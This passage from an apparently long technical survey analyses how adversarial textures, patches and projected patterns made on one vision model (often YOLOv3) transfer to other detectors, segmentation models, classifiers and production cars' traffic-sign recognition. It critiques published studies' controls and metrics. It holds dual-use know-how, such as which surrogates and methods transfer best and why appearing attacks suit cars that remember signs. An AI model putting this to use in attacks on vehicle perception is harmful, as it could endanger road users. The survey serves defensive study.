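A lighting test can have the same weakness as FCA's own evaluation. Li and colleagues varied the brightness tenfold, and their texture's success rate stayed between 96% and 98%. They ran the test in the same renderer they had used to make the texture, and within the brightness range used in training. The result shows that the optimised texture works under the simulated lighting, but real lighting may differ in ways the renderer doesn't model.

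### YOLOv3 compared with other surrogates

Li and colleagues made one texture each on YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN with the same method. A generator based on diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, produces a flat map of the car's surface, and the renderer varies the light and the glossiness of the material. They tested all three textures on nine detectors:

| Target | Noise texture | Made on YOLOv3 | Made on YOLOv5 | Made on Faster R-CNN |
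|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 67.2 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 54.3 |
| YOLOv5 | 78.1 | 34.3 | 8.8 | 51.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 48.7 | 31.9 | 9.0 |
| SSD | 71.6 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 11.7 |
| YOLOv7 | 87.4 | 35.8 | 11.2 | 48.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 91.7 | 47.6 | 40.6 | 61.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 96.8 | 75.6 | 50.6 | 84.7 |
| DETR | 71.9 | 13.8 | 28.6 | 40.0 |
| RT-DETR | 42.6 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 20.0 |

On the six detectors that were black boxes for all three textures, average AP was 33.4 with the YOLOv3 texture, 25.7 with the YOLOv5 texture and 44.4 with the Faster R-CNN texture, compared with 77.0 with noise. The YOLOv5 texture was more effective against YOLOv3 than the texture made on YOLOv3. In Li and colleagues' results, the YOLOv3 texture was better against DETR and the Faster R-CNN texture was better against SSD, although they describe the YOLOv5 texture as the best on every detector.

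The Faster R-CNN texture's success against SSD may come from shared training data. Those two detectors were trained on PASCAL VOC, and the other seven on COCO. Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are much closer to Faster R-CNN in design than SSD is, yet the Faster R-CNN texture was the weakest of the three against both. This pattern agrees with the finding by Staff and colleagues on shared training data. The difference in training data may also explain why Faster R-CNN was the best surrogate in the AdvPatch matrix and the worst here, although the methods and objects also differed.

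Suryanto and colleagues also made an *ACTIVE* texture on YOLOv7. Across the four detectors that were black boxes for both surrogates, average AP was 19.0 with this texture, 34.7 with the YOLOv3 texture and 66.6 with a random one. The YOLOv7 texture gave a lower AP than the YOLOv3 texture on all four, by 5 to 24 points. They attribute this to YOLOv7's greater robustness, reasoning that a texture has to be stronger to fool it. Each study made only one texture per surrogate, so some of the differences could be chance, but in both studies a texture made on a newer YOLO model transferred better than one made on YOLOv3.

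### Scale models

For their physical test, Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3 cars at one-tenth scale. They covered one with an *ACTIVE* texture made on YOLOv3 and left the other normal, then took 240 photographs of each in five real places. Lyu and colleagues did a similar test with two Audi models at one-twelfth scale and 96 photographs of each. Their texture also came from YOLOv3, but they used a text-to-image diffusion model to make it look more natural. The AP values before and after camouflage were:

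| Detector | ACTIVE: normal | ACTIVE: camouflaged | CNCA: normal | CNCA: camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 90.83 | 8.75 | 70.5 | 36.3 |
| YOLOX | 96.25 | 40.41 | 61.9 | 24.4 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.00 | 48.75 | – | – |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.83 | 26.27 | – | – |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 96.25 | 26.25 | – | – |
| SSD | – | – | 70.4 | 23.7 |
| CenterNet | – | – | 84.6 | 62.8 |
| RetinaNet | – | – | 91.7 | 69.2 |

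Both textures lowered AP on every detector. The *ACTIVE* texture had a much stronger effect on YOLOv3 than on the other detectors, perhaps partly because the researchers chose to print the texture that gave the lowest AP on YOLOv3. Lyu and colleagues' texture lowered AP by 46.7 points on SSD, compared with 34.2 on its surrogate. It lowered AP by only about 22 points each on CenterNet and RetinaNet.

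Neither test included a car with a random texture. In the simulator, a random texture lowered YOLOv3's score by about 20 points and Deformable DETR's by 36, so unusual colours alone could explain an unknown part of the physical results. The 240 photographs reduce the influence of any one viewpoint, but they all show the same printed object. A model car may also lack the metallic reflections that hid the FCA texture in the simulator, which would make the test easier for the attacker than one on a full-size car.

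*DTA* shows how hard it is to compare tests on a scale model with tests in a simulator. In a black-box attack on a model car, a physical texture made using the detector EfficientDet-D0 lowered YOLOv4's AP from 96 to 61. In the simulator, a white-box attack with a texture made using YOLOv4 itself lowered AP less, from 99 to 76. However, the cars, viewpoints and scenes were all different.

Li and colleagues came closer to a controlled physical test. They printed five adversarial textures, stuck them in turn on a 1:24 scale model Audi, and took 100 photographs of each. On Faster R-CNN, AP was 99.5 for the normal car, 91.2 with DTA, 89.1 with *ACTIVE*, 87.4 with FCA and 52.9 with their own texture, which they had made on YOLOv5. The weaker textures serve as rough controls. They also covered the car in bright, irregular colours but lowered AP by only around 10 points, so the 46.6-point drop with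 the YOLOv5 texture must come mostly from its particular pattern.

The results with printed textures are also relevant to the dispute about renderers, because FCA's lead in Li and colleagues' rendered images mostly disappeared on a physical object. *ACTIVE* beat FCA on SSD, YOLOv5 and, narrowly, DETR, while FCA was slightly better on Faster R-CNN. *ACTIVE*'s effect on Faster R-CNN was much smaller than in its original simulation, where it cut AP from 87.84 to 41.70.

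### Hiding objects and creating them

All these textures hide a vehicle. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) compared hiding with creating, the kind of appearing attack in which a patch makes the detector report a chosen object. Their patches are meant to work only while sound waves blur the camera's image. They made patches on YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and filmed them from a small research vehicle. They put the hiding patches on a real stop sign and designed the creating patches to be detected as one.

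They scored each video by its best run of consecutive frames, and each video had about 300 frames. If an attack failed in the first half and worked throughout the second, its best 150 frames would give a success rate of 100%, although it worked only half the time. The averages over the best 150 frames were:

| Attack | White-box | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a stop sign | 100% | 98.3% |
| Creating a stop sign | 86.4% | 64.2% |

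Zhu and colleagues suggest that a hiding patch destroys features of the sign that any detector needs. A creating patch has to supply features that the target recognises, which may differ more between detectors. Blurring the image without a patch hid the sign in only 3.3% of frames, so blur alone does not explain the hiding. But Zhu and colleagues did not report results for a plain patch on a blurred sign, and some of the easy transfer could come from covering part of a blurred sign.

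The gap also depends on how long the attack has to last. Over the best 50 frames, the transferred success rates were 100% for hiding and 85.3% for creating. At 30 frames per second, many of the creating patches could therefore fool a detector they were not designed for for a second or two, but not for five seconds as the vehicle approached.

YOLOv3 was the best surrogate for object-creating attacks. Across 150 frames, its patch succeeded in 92.7% of frames on Faster R-CNN and 77.3% on YOLOv5, an average of 85.0%. The YOLOv5 patch averaged 74.3% on its two black-box targets, and the Faster R-CNN patch averaged 33.3%. For object-hiding attacks, all three surrogates averaged at least 97%, so the results were too close to rank them.

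In the digital version of the experiment, hiding attacks transferred only slightly better than creating attacks, at average rates of 64.2% and 59.1%. That test covered eight kinds of object, including people, who were the hardest to hide, and it counted every image instead of the best run. It also required the patch to have no effect in the unblurred image, which the driving test measured separately. The near-perfect transfer of hiding attacks on the road may therefore apply mainly to stop signs and to the most favourable part of each video.

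## Transfer between detection, segmentation and classification

In cross-task transfer, an attack made on one model causes errors in a model designed for a different task. For example, a patch made on YOLOv3 might also mislead a classifier that reads road signs or a segmentation model that marks out the road. Most experiments use faint changes across the whole image, and only a few use YOLOv3 as the surrogate.

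### What the models share

Models for different tasks often have the same backbone. Developers commonly train a network to classify ImageNet photographs, replace its last layers with a new output stage, and continue training it on labelled boxes or pixels. YOLOv3's backbone, Darknet-53, also works as an ImageNet classifier. Researchers have built both Faster R-CNN detectors and segmentation models on another classifier, VGG-16. A pattern that disrupts VGG-16's features could affect the classifier and the models built on it.

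The output stages differ more. A conspicuous patch can determine a classifier's single label by outweighing the rest of the image. A detector, however, can report both the patch and the object next to it, and a segmentation model may mislabel only the pixels under the patch.

The models may also receive the same object at different sizes. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) resized whole video frames to 416 by 416 pixels for YOLOv3, but gave two road-sign classifiers only a cut-out of the sign, resized to 32 by 32. A sign 200 pixels wide in a 1,440-pixel-wide frame would therefore be about 58 pixels wide for YOLOv3 and 32 for the classifiers. If the sign were farther away and 60 pixels wide in the frame, it would be about 17 pixels wide for YOLOv3 but still 32 for the classifiers. A pattern optimised for one model may thus be too fine or too coarse for another.

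### From detection to segmentation

An early test of cross-task transfer came from Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*. They treated both tasks as many small classification problems, one for each pixel in segmentation and one for each proposed region in detection. Their method gives every pixel or region n a random wrong label and looks for a faint perturbation r that makes the wrong label score higher than the correct one:

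minimise over r:  Σ [ f(n, correct label) − f(n, wrong label) ]

Here f is the model's score for a label on the altered image x + r. Each step uses only the pixels or regions that the model still labels correctly. Altering an image can change which regions a detector proposes, so Xie and colleagues optimised against about 3,000 proposals per image instead of the usual 300.

They used two versions of Faster R-CNN and two of FCN, a segmentation network that predicts a coarse map of category scores and enlarges it to the size of the image. The scores below are mAP for the detectors and mean IoU for the segmentation models. For segmentation, IoU compares the pixels the model assigns to a category with the pixels that actually belong to it.

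| Perturbation made on | Faster R-CNN (ZFNet) | Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | FCN (AlexNet) | FCN (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 |
| Faster R-CNN (ZFNet) | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 |
| FCN (AlexNet) | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 |
| FCN (VGG-16) | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 |

The perturbation made on the VGG-16 detector lowered the VGG-16 segmentation model's score by 11.8 points, the AlexNet segmentation model's by 1.2, and the ZFNet detector's by 1.9. Sharing a backbone therefore mattered more than sharing a task. ZFNet is a modified AlexNet, and the perturbation made on the ZFNet detector likewise lowered the AlexNet segmentation model's score more (by 11%) than the VGG-16 segmentation model's (by 5%).

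Transfer was stronger still when the models shared both the backbone and the task. In a separate test, a perturbation made on the VGG-16 detector lowered the mAP of another VGG-16 Faster R-CNN, trained on more photographs, by 24 points. The experiment cannot show whether the architecture or the weights matter more, because networks with the same backbone usually start from the same ImageNet weights.

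Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of their perturbations to check that the pattern mattered. On the VGG-16 detector, the intact perturbation lowered mAP from 69.14 to 5.92, while the shuffled one lowered it only to 68.68. Shuffling preserves the size of the changes but destroys their arrangement, so it serves as a control, like a random patch.

Suryanto and colleagues tested transfer from YOLOv3 itself. They took their *ACTIVE* texture, optimised only to lower YOLOv3's detection scores, and showed simulated cars covered in it to MaX-DeepLab and Axial-DeepLab, two segmentation models that also separate individual objects. They used versions trained on COCO or on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The results are pixel accuracy for the car label, so a lower value means that the model recognised less of the car:

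| Texture | MaX-DeepLab (Cityscapes) | Axial-DeepLab (Cityscapes) | MaX-DeepLab (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal car | 90.70 | 92.76 | 89.77 |
| Random texture | 78.20 | 88.24 | 81.68 |
| Ordinary camouflage | 50.23 | 74.78 | 64.11 |
| ER | 71.55 | 85.70 | 71.17 |
| DTA | 31.53 | 55.68 | 32.85 |
| ACTIVE | 17.45 | 32.04 | 23.46 |

The *ACTIVE* texture transferred to all three models. In the example images, they labelled the camouflaged car as road or gave it no label. On the Cityscapes version of MaX-DeepLab, the texture lowered accuracy by 73 points, but ordinary camouflage alone lowered it by 40. Optimisation therefore accounts for 33 points, or 61 if the control is the random texture. Ordinary camouflage contributed less on the other two models, where *ACTIVE* lowered accuracy by 41 to 43 points more than ordinary camouflage did.

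The ER texture was slightly more effective than ordinary camouflage against YOLOv3, but clearly less effective against all three segmentation models.

The two versions of MaX-DeepLab also allow a rough test of whether shared training data helps transfer, since YOLOv3 was trained on COCO. Compared with ordinary camouflage, *ACTIVE* lowered accuracy by 40.7 points on the COCO version and 32.8 on the Cityscapes version. Compared with a random texture, the drop was slightly larger on the Cityscapes version, at 60.8 points versus 58.2. Because the version with the larger drop depends on the control, this comparison gives little support to the idea that shared data drives the transfer.

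Neither segmentation model has YOLOv3's backbone, but the effect was much larger than the 1 to 4 points that Xie and colleagues found between models with different backbones. The kind of attack probably explains most of the difference. Xie and colleagues used nearly invisible perturbations, whereas a camouflage texture can replace all of a car's visible paint with any colours, leaving few pixels that look like an ordinary car. Suryanto and colleagues left out high camera positions because Cityscapes has none, so the figures apply to views from near street level.

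### From segmentation to detection

In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, a perturbation made on the VGG-16 segmentation model lowered the VGG-16 detector's mAP by 12.6 points, close to the 11.8 points lost in the transfer from detection to segmentation. The AlexNet perturbation lowered it by only 0.3 points.

Perturbations from several models were more effective against a new model when added together. Xie and colleagues tested this on R-FCN, a detector with a 101-layer ResNet backbone that none of the surrogates had. Its mAP was 80.20 on clean images, between 73.86 and 77.09 with a perturbation from one model, and 64.52 with all four added together. The combined perturbation was larger than any single one but still faint. They ran this test on only 110 images.

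Li, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Homogeneity*, found much stronger transfer without a shared backbone. They had noticed that perturbations look different depending on the model that produces them. Against an ordinary classifier, the optimiser finds something like fine noise. Against a classifier trained to resist attacks, it finds broad areas that change in the same direction. They therefore divided the image into stripes and added a small network that links the gradients within each stripe:

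y = γ_k · (x − μ_k) / σ_k + β_k

In this formula, x is the value at one pixel in stripe k, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation over the stripe. The network learns γ_k and β_k. The attack uses only the sign of the result, y, to move each colour value up or down by a fixed amount. If γ_k is 1, β_k is 2, and the standardised values in a stripe lie between −1.5 and 1.5, then y lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so every pixel in the stripe moves up. After training, the network produced nearly the same stripes for any photograph, so one pattern could be used for all of them.

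In the cross-task test, images altered to attack the segmentation model DeepLab-v3+ (Xception backbone) were then run through a Faster R-CNN detector (VGG-16 backbone). The striped pattern lowered the detector's mAP the most, from 69.2 on clean images to 31.6. Three older attacks, which compute a new perturbation for every image, each lowered it by at least 26 points, to 43.1, 41.6 and 36.2.

These perturbations were far larger than the ones Xie and colleagues used. At the default limit in *Regional Homogeneity*, each colour value may change by 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Xie and colleagues measured the visibility of a perturbation as the root mean square of the change per pixel, with brightness scaled to between 0 and 1. Moving all three colour values of every pixel by 16 gives

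√3 × 16/255 = 0.11

Their own perturbations averaged 0.0015 to 0.003, so the change in *Regional Homogeneity* could be about 35 to 70 times as large.

At that size, any visible stripes may do some of the damage. Li, Bai and colleagues tested this on a defended classifier. Stripes with random signs raised its error rate by 14.0 points and optimised stripes raised it by 24.6, so more than half of the effect required no optimisation. They did not report results for random stripes on the detector, so it is unclear how much of its 38-point loss is due to transfer from the segmentation model.

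Li, Bai and colleagues suspected that their stripes mainly disturb early layers, which respond to simple textures and edges. Models for different tasks tend to have similar early layers, which would explain why the pattern works across tasks. The researchers based this hypothesis on how the results looked; for instance, a grid pattern tended to make classifiers output "quilt" or "shower curtain".

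### From classification to detection

Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, reported that attacks on classifiers had no visible effect on detectors. They used the classifiers VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to make faint perturbations, then ran the altered images through the detectors Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, and through Mask R-CNN, which also outlines each object. They gave example images but no detection scores, so smaller losses of confidence could have gone unnoticed.

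They blamed cropping, because a detector classifies small regions of an image. ResNet-50 classified one of their altered photographs of a Labrador as a tennis ball with 75.65% confidence. Removing one line of pixels lowered the confidence to 50.25%, and cropping slightly more restored a dog label. Rotating the photograph by one degree also removed the effect.

This explanation fits the detectors only loosely. Faster R-CNN runs its backbone over the whole image and then crops the resulting features, not the pixels. RetinaNet crops nothing because it is a one-stage detector. Resizing the whole image for the detector could still have weakened such fragile perturbations.

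The attacks may have been too weak to transfer to any other model. The Labrador image made on ResNet-50 also failed to fool VGG-16, which does the same task, and Gurbaxani and Mishra had similar results with other pairs of classifiers. Two of their three methods aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder to transfer than an attack that accepts any error. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether the change of task prevented transfer.

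Dispersion reduction is a method designed for cross-task transfer. Ordinary attacks follow the gradient of a loss that depends on the correct label and on the task, and *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019) argues that this limits their effect on other tasks. The method needs no label. It takes the feature map from a middle layer of a classifier and alters the image in small steps to make the map flatter:

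minimise over x′:  standard deviation of F_k(x′), with no colour value changed by more than ε

Suppose that four positions in F_k, the feature map at layer k, have the values 0, 0, 8 and 0, because a feature such as a wheel appears at the third position. The standard deviation is about 3.5. If the attack changes the values to 2, 2, 2 and 2, the standard deviation falls to zero, and later layers no longer receive information about where the wheel is. A detector needs that information to place a box, and a segmentation model needs it to label pixels.

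A later version of the paper, *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019), argues mathematically that flattening the feature map lowers any later activation that was high for the natural image, whatever the task. This argument applies to the network whose features the attack flattens. The attack can work on a detector with another backbone only if it also flattens that backbone's features. In the earlier version, attacks on middle layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-152 transferred better than attacks on other layers.

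Both methods change the whole image. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested patches. They took ten existing patches, which other researchers had optimised on the classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, and pasted them onto COCO photographs with and without added image noise. The mAP of five detectors was:

| Detector | Clean | Patch | Patch and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
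| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 |

The patches alone lowered mAP by only 3 to 4 points. All five detectors lost 8% to 9% of their score, although their designs differ. Covering part of each photograph would probably affect every detector about equally, so it could explain most or all of the loss. Kumar and Agarwal did not test a plain patch of the same size, which would have shown how much of the loss came from covering the image.

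Adding noise lowered mAP by a further 13 to 18 points. The paper describes this as transfer of the combined attack, but the detectors were not tested on noisy photographs without a patch. Noise alone makes objects harder to detect, so the further loss cannot be attributed to the patch.

Their results on classifiers give some indication that noise and patches interact. Accuracy on ResNet-50, which was not used to make the patches, fell from 82.70% to 60.85% with a patch, but the reported attack success rate was only 7.04%. An attack therefore seems to count as successful only if the model outputs the specific wrong label that the patch was designed to produce. Noise alone should rarely produce that label, yet adding one type of noise raised the success rate to 27.72%. There is no equivalent measure for the detectors.

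The same patches harmed most classifiers much more than they harmed detectors. VGG-16's accuracy fell by 32 points, although it was also a black-box target. Two transformer-based classifiers lost only 2 points each, so a classifier's design also matters. The gap between VGG-16 and the detectors is consistent with their different outputs, but its size is uncertain because accuracy and mAP are different measures and the photographs came from different datasets.

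### From detection to classification

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto and colleagues tested transfer between detectors and classifiers in both directions. They used a projector to shine coloured patterns onto a real stop sign. The patterns covered the sign, so they were closer to camouflage than to a patch. They optimised a pattern for each of four models: YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN, and the road-sign classifiers Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN. They filmed the sign from many distances and angles, which gave several thousand frames per pattern, and counted a frame as a success if the model did not report a stop sign.

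The table gives success rates in percent at two indoor light levels. A level of 180 lux was the normal lighting in the lecture theatre, and 120 lux was slightly dimmer:

| Pattern made on | Light (lux) | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | Gtsrb-CNN | Lisa-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 120 | 100.0 | 73.4 | 0.0 | 21.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 120 | 98.7 | 97.1 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 120 | 40.5 | 37.0 | 99.9 | 51.4 |
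| Lisa-CNN | 120 | 29.4 | 28.1 | 6.8 | 100.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 180 | 99.9 | 4.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 180 | 96.3 | 91.0 | 0.2 | 54.8 |
| Gtsrb-CNN | 180 | 12.3 | 2.0 | 85.7 | 13.4 |
| Lisa-CNN | 180 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 35.7 | 100.0 |

At 120 lux, the pattern made on YOLOv3 succeeded in every frame on YOLOv3 and in none on Gtsrb-CNN. On average, patterns made on detectors succeeded in 9% of frames on the classifiers, while patterns made on classifiers succeeded in 34% on the detectors. At 180 lux the order reversed, with averages of 22% from detectors to classifiers and 6% from classifiers to detectors. These results are not enough to conclude that transfer is easier in one direction, especially as each row tests only one pattern.

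Transfer between the two detectors was also unstable. The YOLOv3 pattern succeeded in 73.4% of frames on Mask R-CNN at 120 lux but in only 4.0% at 180 lux, even though it still succeeded in almost every frame on YOLOv3. The Mask R-CNN pattern stayed above 96% on YOLOv3. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that fitting a pattern to a more complex model helps it transfer.

Transfer to the classifiers appeared to increase in brighter light. At 440 lux, the YOLOv3 pattern had only 49.5% success on YOLOv3 itself, but 40.3% on Gtsrb-CNN and 40.9% on Lisa-CNN. The pattern made on Gtsrb-CNN had 43.7% success on that model. Because the detector's pattern worked about as well on Gtsrb-CNN as the classifier's own, the classifier was probably failing for a reason other than the pattern. Lovisotto and colleagues created the brighter conditions by pointing a floodlight at the sign, and the glare may have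 been enough to cause the failures. They reported results for the sign without a projection at 180 lux but not at 440.

The classifiers' own weaknesses probably explain much of the transfer at lower light levels too. When Lovisotto and colleagues retrained both classifiers from scratch with ordinary training, none of the patterns fooled them in an appreciable share of frames at any light level. Even the patterns made on the original Gtsrb-CNN and Lisa-CNN, which had fooled those models in at least 99.9% of frames at 120 lux, fooled the retrained copies in 0.0%. The retrained models were 98.47% and 95.9% accurate on ordinary test images, so they were not labelling everything a stop sign.

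This also affects how to interpret the study's results on adversarial training, a defence in which developers include attacked images in the training data. At 120 lux, the original Gtsrb-CNN's pattern caused a normally retrained version to fail in 0.0% of frames and an adversarially trained version to fail in 16.1%. Changing the weights through normal retraining was therefore enough to stop the transfer, although Lovisotto and colleagues credit adversarial training with reducing it. They suspected that the original classifiers had seen too little variation in training.

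They also tried the patterns on Google Vision, a commercial service that returns labelled boxes and whose weights are not public. At 120 lux, the service missed the stop sign in every tested frame with either the YOLOv3 or the Mask R-CNN pattern, in 72.4% of frames with the Gtsrb-CNN pattern and in 77.1% with the Lisa-CNN pattern. The service often missed distant signs even without an attack, so the researchers excluded frames filmed from more than 6 metres away. They did not report how often it missed the sign without an attack in the remaining frames.

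Those ordinary misses may have been common. At 300 lux, the Gtsrb-CNN pattern succeeded in 2.0% of frames on YOLOv3 and 2.9% on Mask R-CNN, but in 47.6% on Google Vision. At 600 lux, where the classifier patterns had almost no effect on either detector, Google Vision still missed the sign in 16% to 21% of frames. The YOLOv3 pattern's perfect score in dim light is still strong evidence of transfer to an unknown model, because Google Vision detected the sign in about a quarter of frames when the classifier patterns were used in the same light.

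## Tests on commercial vehicles

Many production cars read road signs with a front camera and show the result on the dashboard. Outsiders do not know which model such a system runs, which photographs its makers trained it on, or how it turns detections in single frames into a symbol on the display. A production car is therefore a stricter test of transfer than the research detectors, which were black boxes only because the experimenters chose not to use their weights.

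### Thirty combinations on four cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at NDSS 2025) reports tests of published attacks on four production cars. The researchers reproduced three hiding attacks and generated each one using two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The targets were stop signs and speed-limit signs. None of the patterns tested on the cars was generated using YOLOv3.

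Three attacks on two surrogates make six tests for each car and type of sign. The study has 30 combinations in total, so it covers five pairings of car and sign type rather than all eight. Presumably some of the cars recognize only one of the two types, and hiding a sign can't be tested on a car that doesn't recognize it.

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded. The average success rate in the original papers was 51.6%, which would have meant about 15 successes. Both successful attacks were in stop-sign tests on the same car, and each worked in all three runs. No attack worked on the other three cars, so the overall rate describes none of the cars well.

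The two percentages also measure different things. Papers on research detectors usually report the share of images or video frames in which the model fails. In a vehicle test, each drive past a sign gives a single result, which is whether the sign appears on the dashboard.

### How a car remembers a sign

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars use what they call spatial memorization, in which the system keeps a sign it has detected at a location even if the camera then loses it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment of the approach at which the car would otherwise have detected the sign, whereas an appearing attack has to work only once.

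If the car has n independent chances to detect the sign, and the attack succeeds with probability p at each, the overall success rates are

hiding: pⁿ  
appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If there are ten such moments, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each one succeeds in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of drives. An appearing attack with a 10% success rate at each one succeeds in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, of drives. Hiding the sign in 90% of drives would require a success rate of about 99% at each moment.

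Consecutive frames show almost the same view, so real detection moments are not independent. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, the overall rates would go back to 90% and 10%. The rates for a real approach probably fall in between, because the distance, angle and lighting change gradually.

Wang and colleagues also recalculated the success of attacks on research models as if those models had sign memory. SIB, an older attack on stop signs, had a white-box success rate of 87.1% per frame on YOLOv3 but only 45.1% at the system level. Under the simple formula, about six independent moments would produce the same drop:

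ln(0.451) / ln(0.871) ≈ 5.8

So if the car had such a memory, the attack would fail on more than half of drives past the sign, even if the attacker had full access to YOLOv3's weights.

Sign memory also affects how some earlier road tests should be interpreted. The TPatch experiments, for example, scored each video by the attack's best run of consecutive frames. A car that remembers signs would need to detect the stop sign only once outside that run to store it.

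Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate on production cars, because the one car without it also resisted every attack in tests on stop signs. Its resistance must come from something else, such as a different model, training photographs or camera, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect the systems to find out which. The car that two attacks did fool had a memory, so those attacks must have kept the sign hidden throughout the approach.

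### The 2019 test

Five years earlier, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman had reported a much higher success rate in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different limit, printed them at full size, and placed them around a test track with unaltered signs. They then drove past at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap.

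The surrogates were two small classifiers trained on German speed-limit signs, so the result is evidence that attacks can transfer to a commercial system, but not that they can transfer from a detector.

The 40% figure also applies only to carefully selected signs. The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their attacks to transfer, so they first displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from different positions. They then tested the photographs on a classifier that was not used to make the signs. About 100 candidates fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it classified the unaltered sign correctly, and the researchers then chose the final set by hand.

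The success rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the printed signs or from all the original candidates. If 12 of 30 printed signs had worked, the rate would have been 40% of the printed signs but 0.8% of the candidates. Some of the rejected candidates might also have worked, so the success rate without this selection is unknown. Wang and colleagues set out to test attacks that other researchers had already published, rather than to search for the examples most likely to transfer.

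The two studies also counted opposite outcomes as success. Morgulis and colleagues recorded a failure whenever the car showed no sign, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable response to an attack. In a hiding test, that would be a success. They did count it as a success when the recognition system froze for about a minute, which they had not expected and could not explain. The 40% therefore includes both wrong speed limits and freezes, and cannot be compared directly with the 6.67%.

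The track test did not include control signs with unoptimised marks as strong as the adversarial ones, so it does not show how often the car misreads a damaged sign anyway. The researchers needed fairly strong alterations for the effect to survive printing, and restricted them to shades of grey to resemble wear or sun damage.

### A later test with appearing attacks

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports far more success than Wang and colleagues had, but with appearing attacks. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image diffusion model to produce a poster that a detector identifies as a road sign. The surrogate was YOLOv5. The researchers tested two posters, one meant to register as a 5 km/h limit and the other as a "Children Crossing" sign, on two production cars of different, unnamed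 brands. They drove each car past ten times per scenario.

The attacks succeeded in 97% of runs. A run counted as a success if the intended sign appeared on the dashboard or central display, where a researcher in the back seat could see it. After each run, the team moved the car away from the site so that a sign still in the car's memory would not be counted again.

This result is what one would expect if memory favours appearing attacks. In outdoor recordings, a DiffSign poster imitating a stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in only 47.8% of frames at night. With ten independent moments, the formula would turn this into an overall rate of

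1 − 0.522¹⁰ ≈ 99.8%

Ma and colleagues expect their night-time attack to reach a 100% success rate at the system level for stop signs, but they did not measure this on a car.

Memory is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference, since DiffSign also transferred unusually well between research detectors. Ma and colleagues compared it with older appearing attacks in 1,000 digitally composed scenes. NDD is an earlier diffusion-based method, which they tested both with and without the word "STOP" on the poster:

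| Attack | Surrogate | Success on the surrogate | Mean success on the seven other detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIB | YOLOv3 | 98.6% | 5.4% |
| NDD without "STOP" | YOLOv5 | 8.3% | 16.3% |
| NDD with "STOP" | YOLOv5 | 39.9% | 46.7% |
| DiffSign | YOLOv5 | 82.2% | 82.8% |

SIB is the only attack in the table made on YOLOv3. It worked almost perfectly on that model, but its success rate on the other detectors ranged from 0.5% on YOLOv5 to 20.4% on Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which they consider typical of methods that optimise individual pixels. Because SIB and DiffSign differ in both method and surrogate model, the comparison does not show how well DiffSign would have transferred from YOLOv3.

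The diffusion-based posters probably transfer because they keep some features of real signs. When Ma and colleagues removed only the word from the description of a stop sign, the posters succeeded in 82% of scenes. When they removed the shape, colour, word and pattern, success fell to 54%. People relied much more on the word, as only 19% recognised a stop sign without it. These posters resemble counterfeit signs that use the features detectors have in common, whereas SIB seems to exploit peculiarities of YOLOv3.

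Removing the part of the loss that rewards detection cut success in the digital scenes to 0.9% for stop signs and 0.3% for speed-limit signs, so resemblance to a sign was not enough by itself. Ma and colleagues did not report an equivalent control on the production cars, such as an unoptimised poster of similar shape and colours, so it is unclear how much of the 97% was due to the optimisation and how much to the car's general tendency to report sign-like objects.

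A car may also show a false stop sign on its display without braking. Ma and colleagues tested braking in the CARLA simulator with a research driving system. The DiffSign poster made the simulated car stop in all ten runs, while SIB and both versions of NDD never did. The difference appears to come from detection distance, since a simulated car that first detected a false stop sign at close range had too little time to react. In a separate outdoor comparison, YOLOv3 detected the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 metres but the SIB pattern only from about 15, even though SIB was made using YOLOv3.

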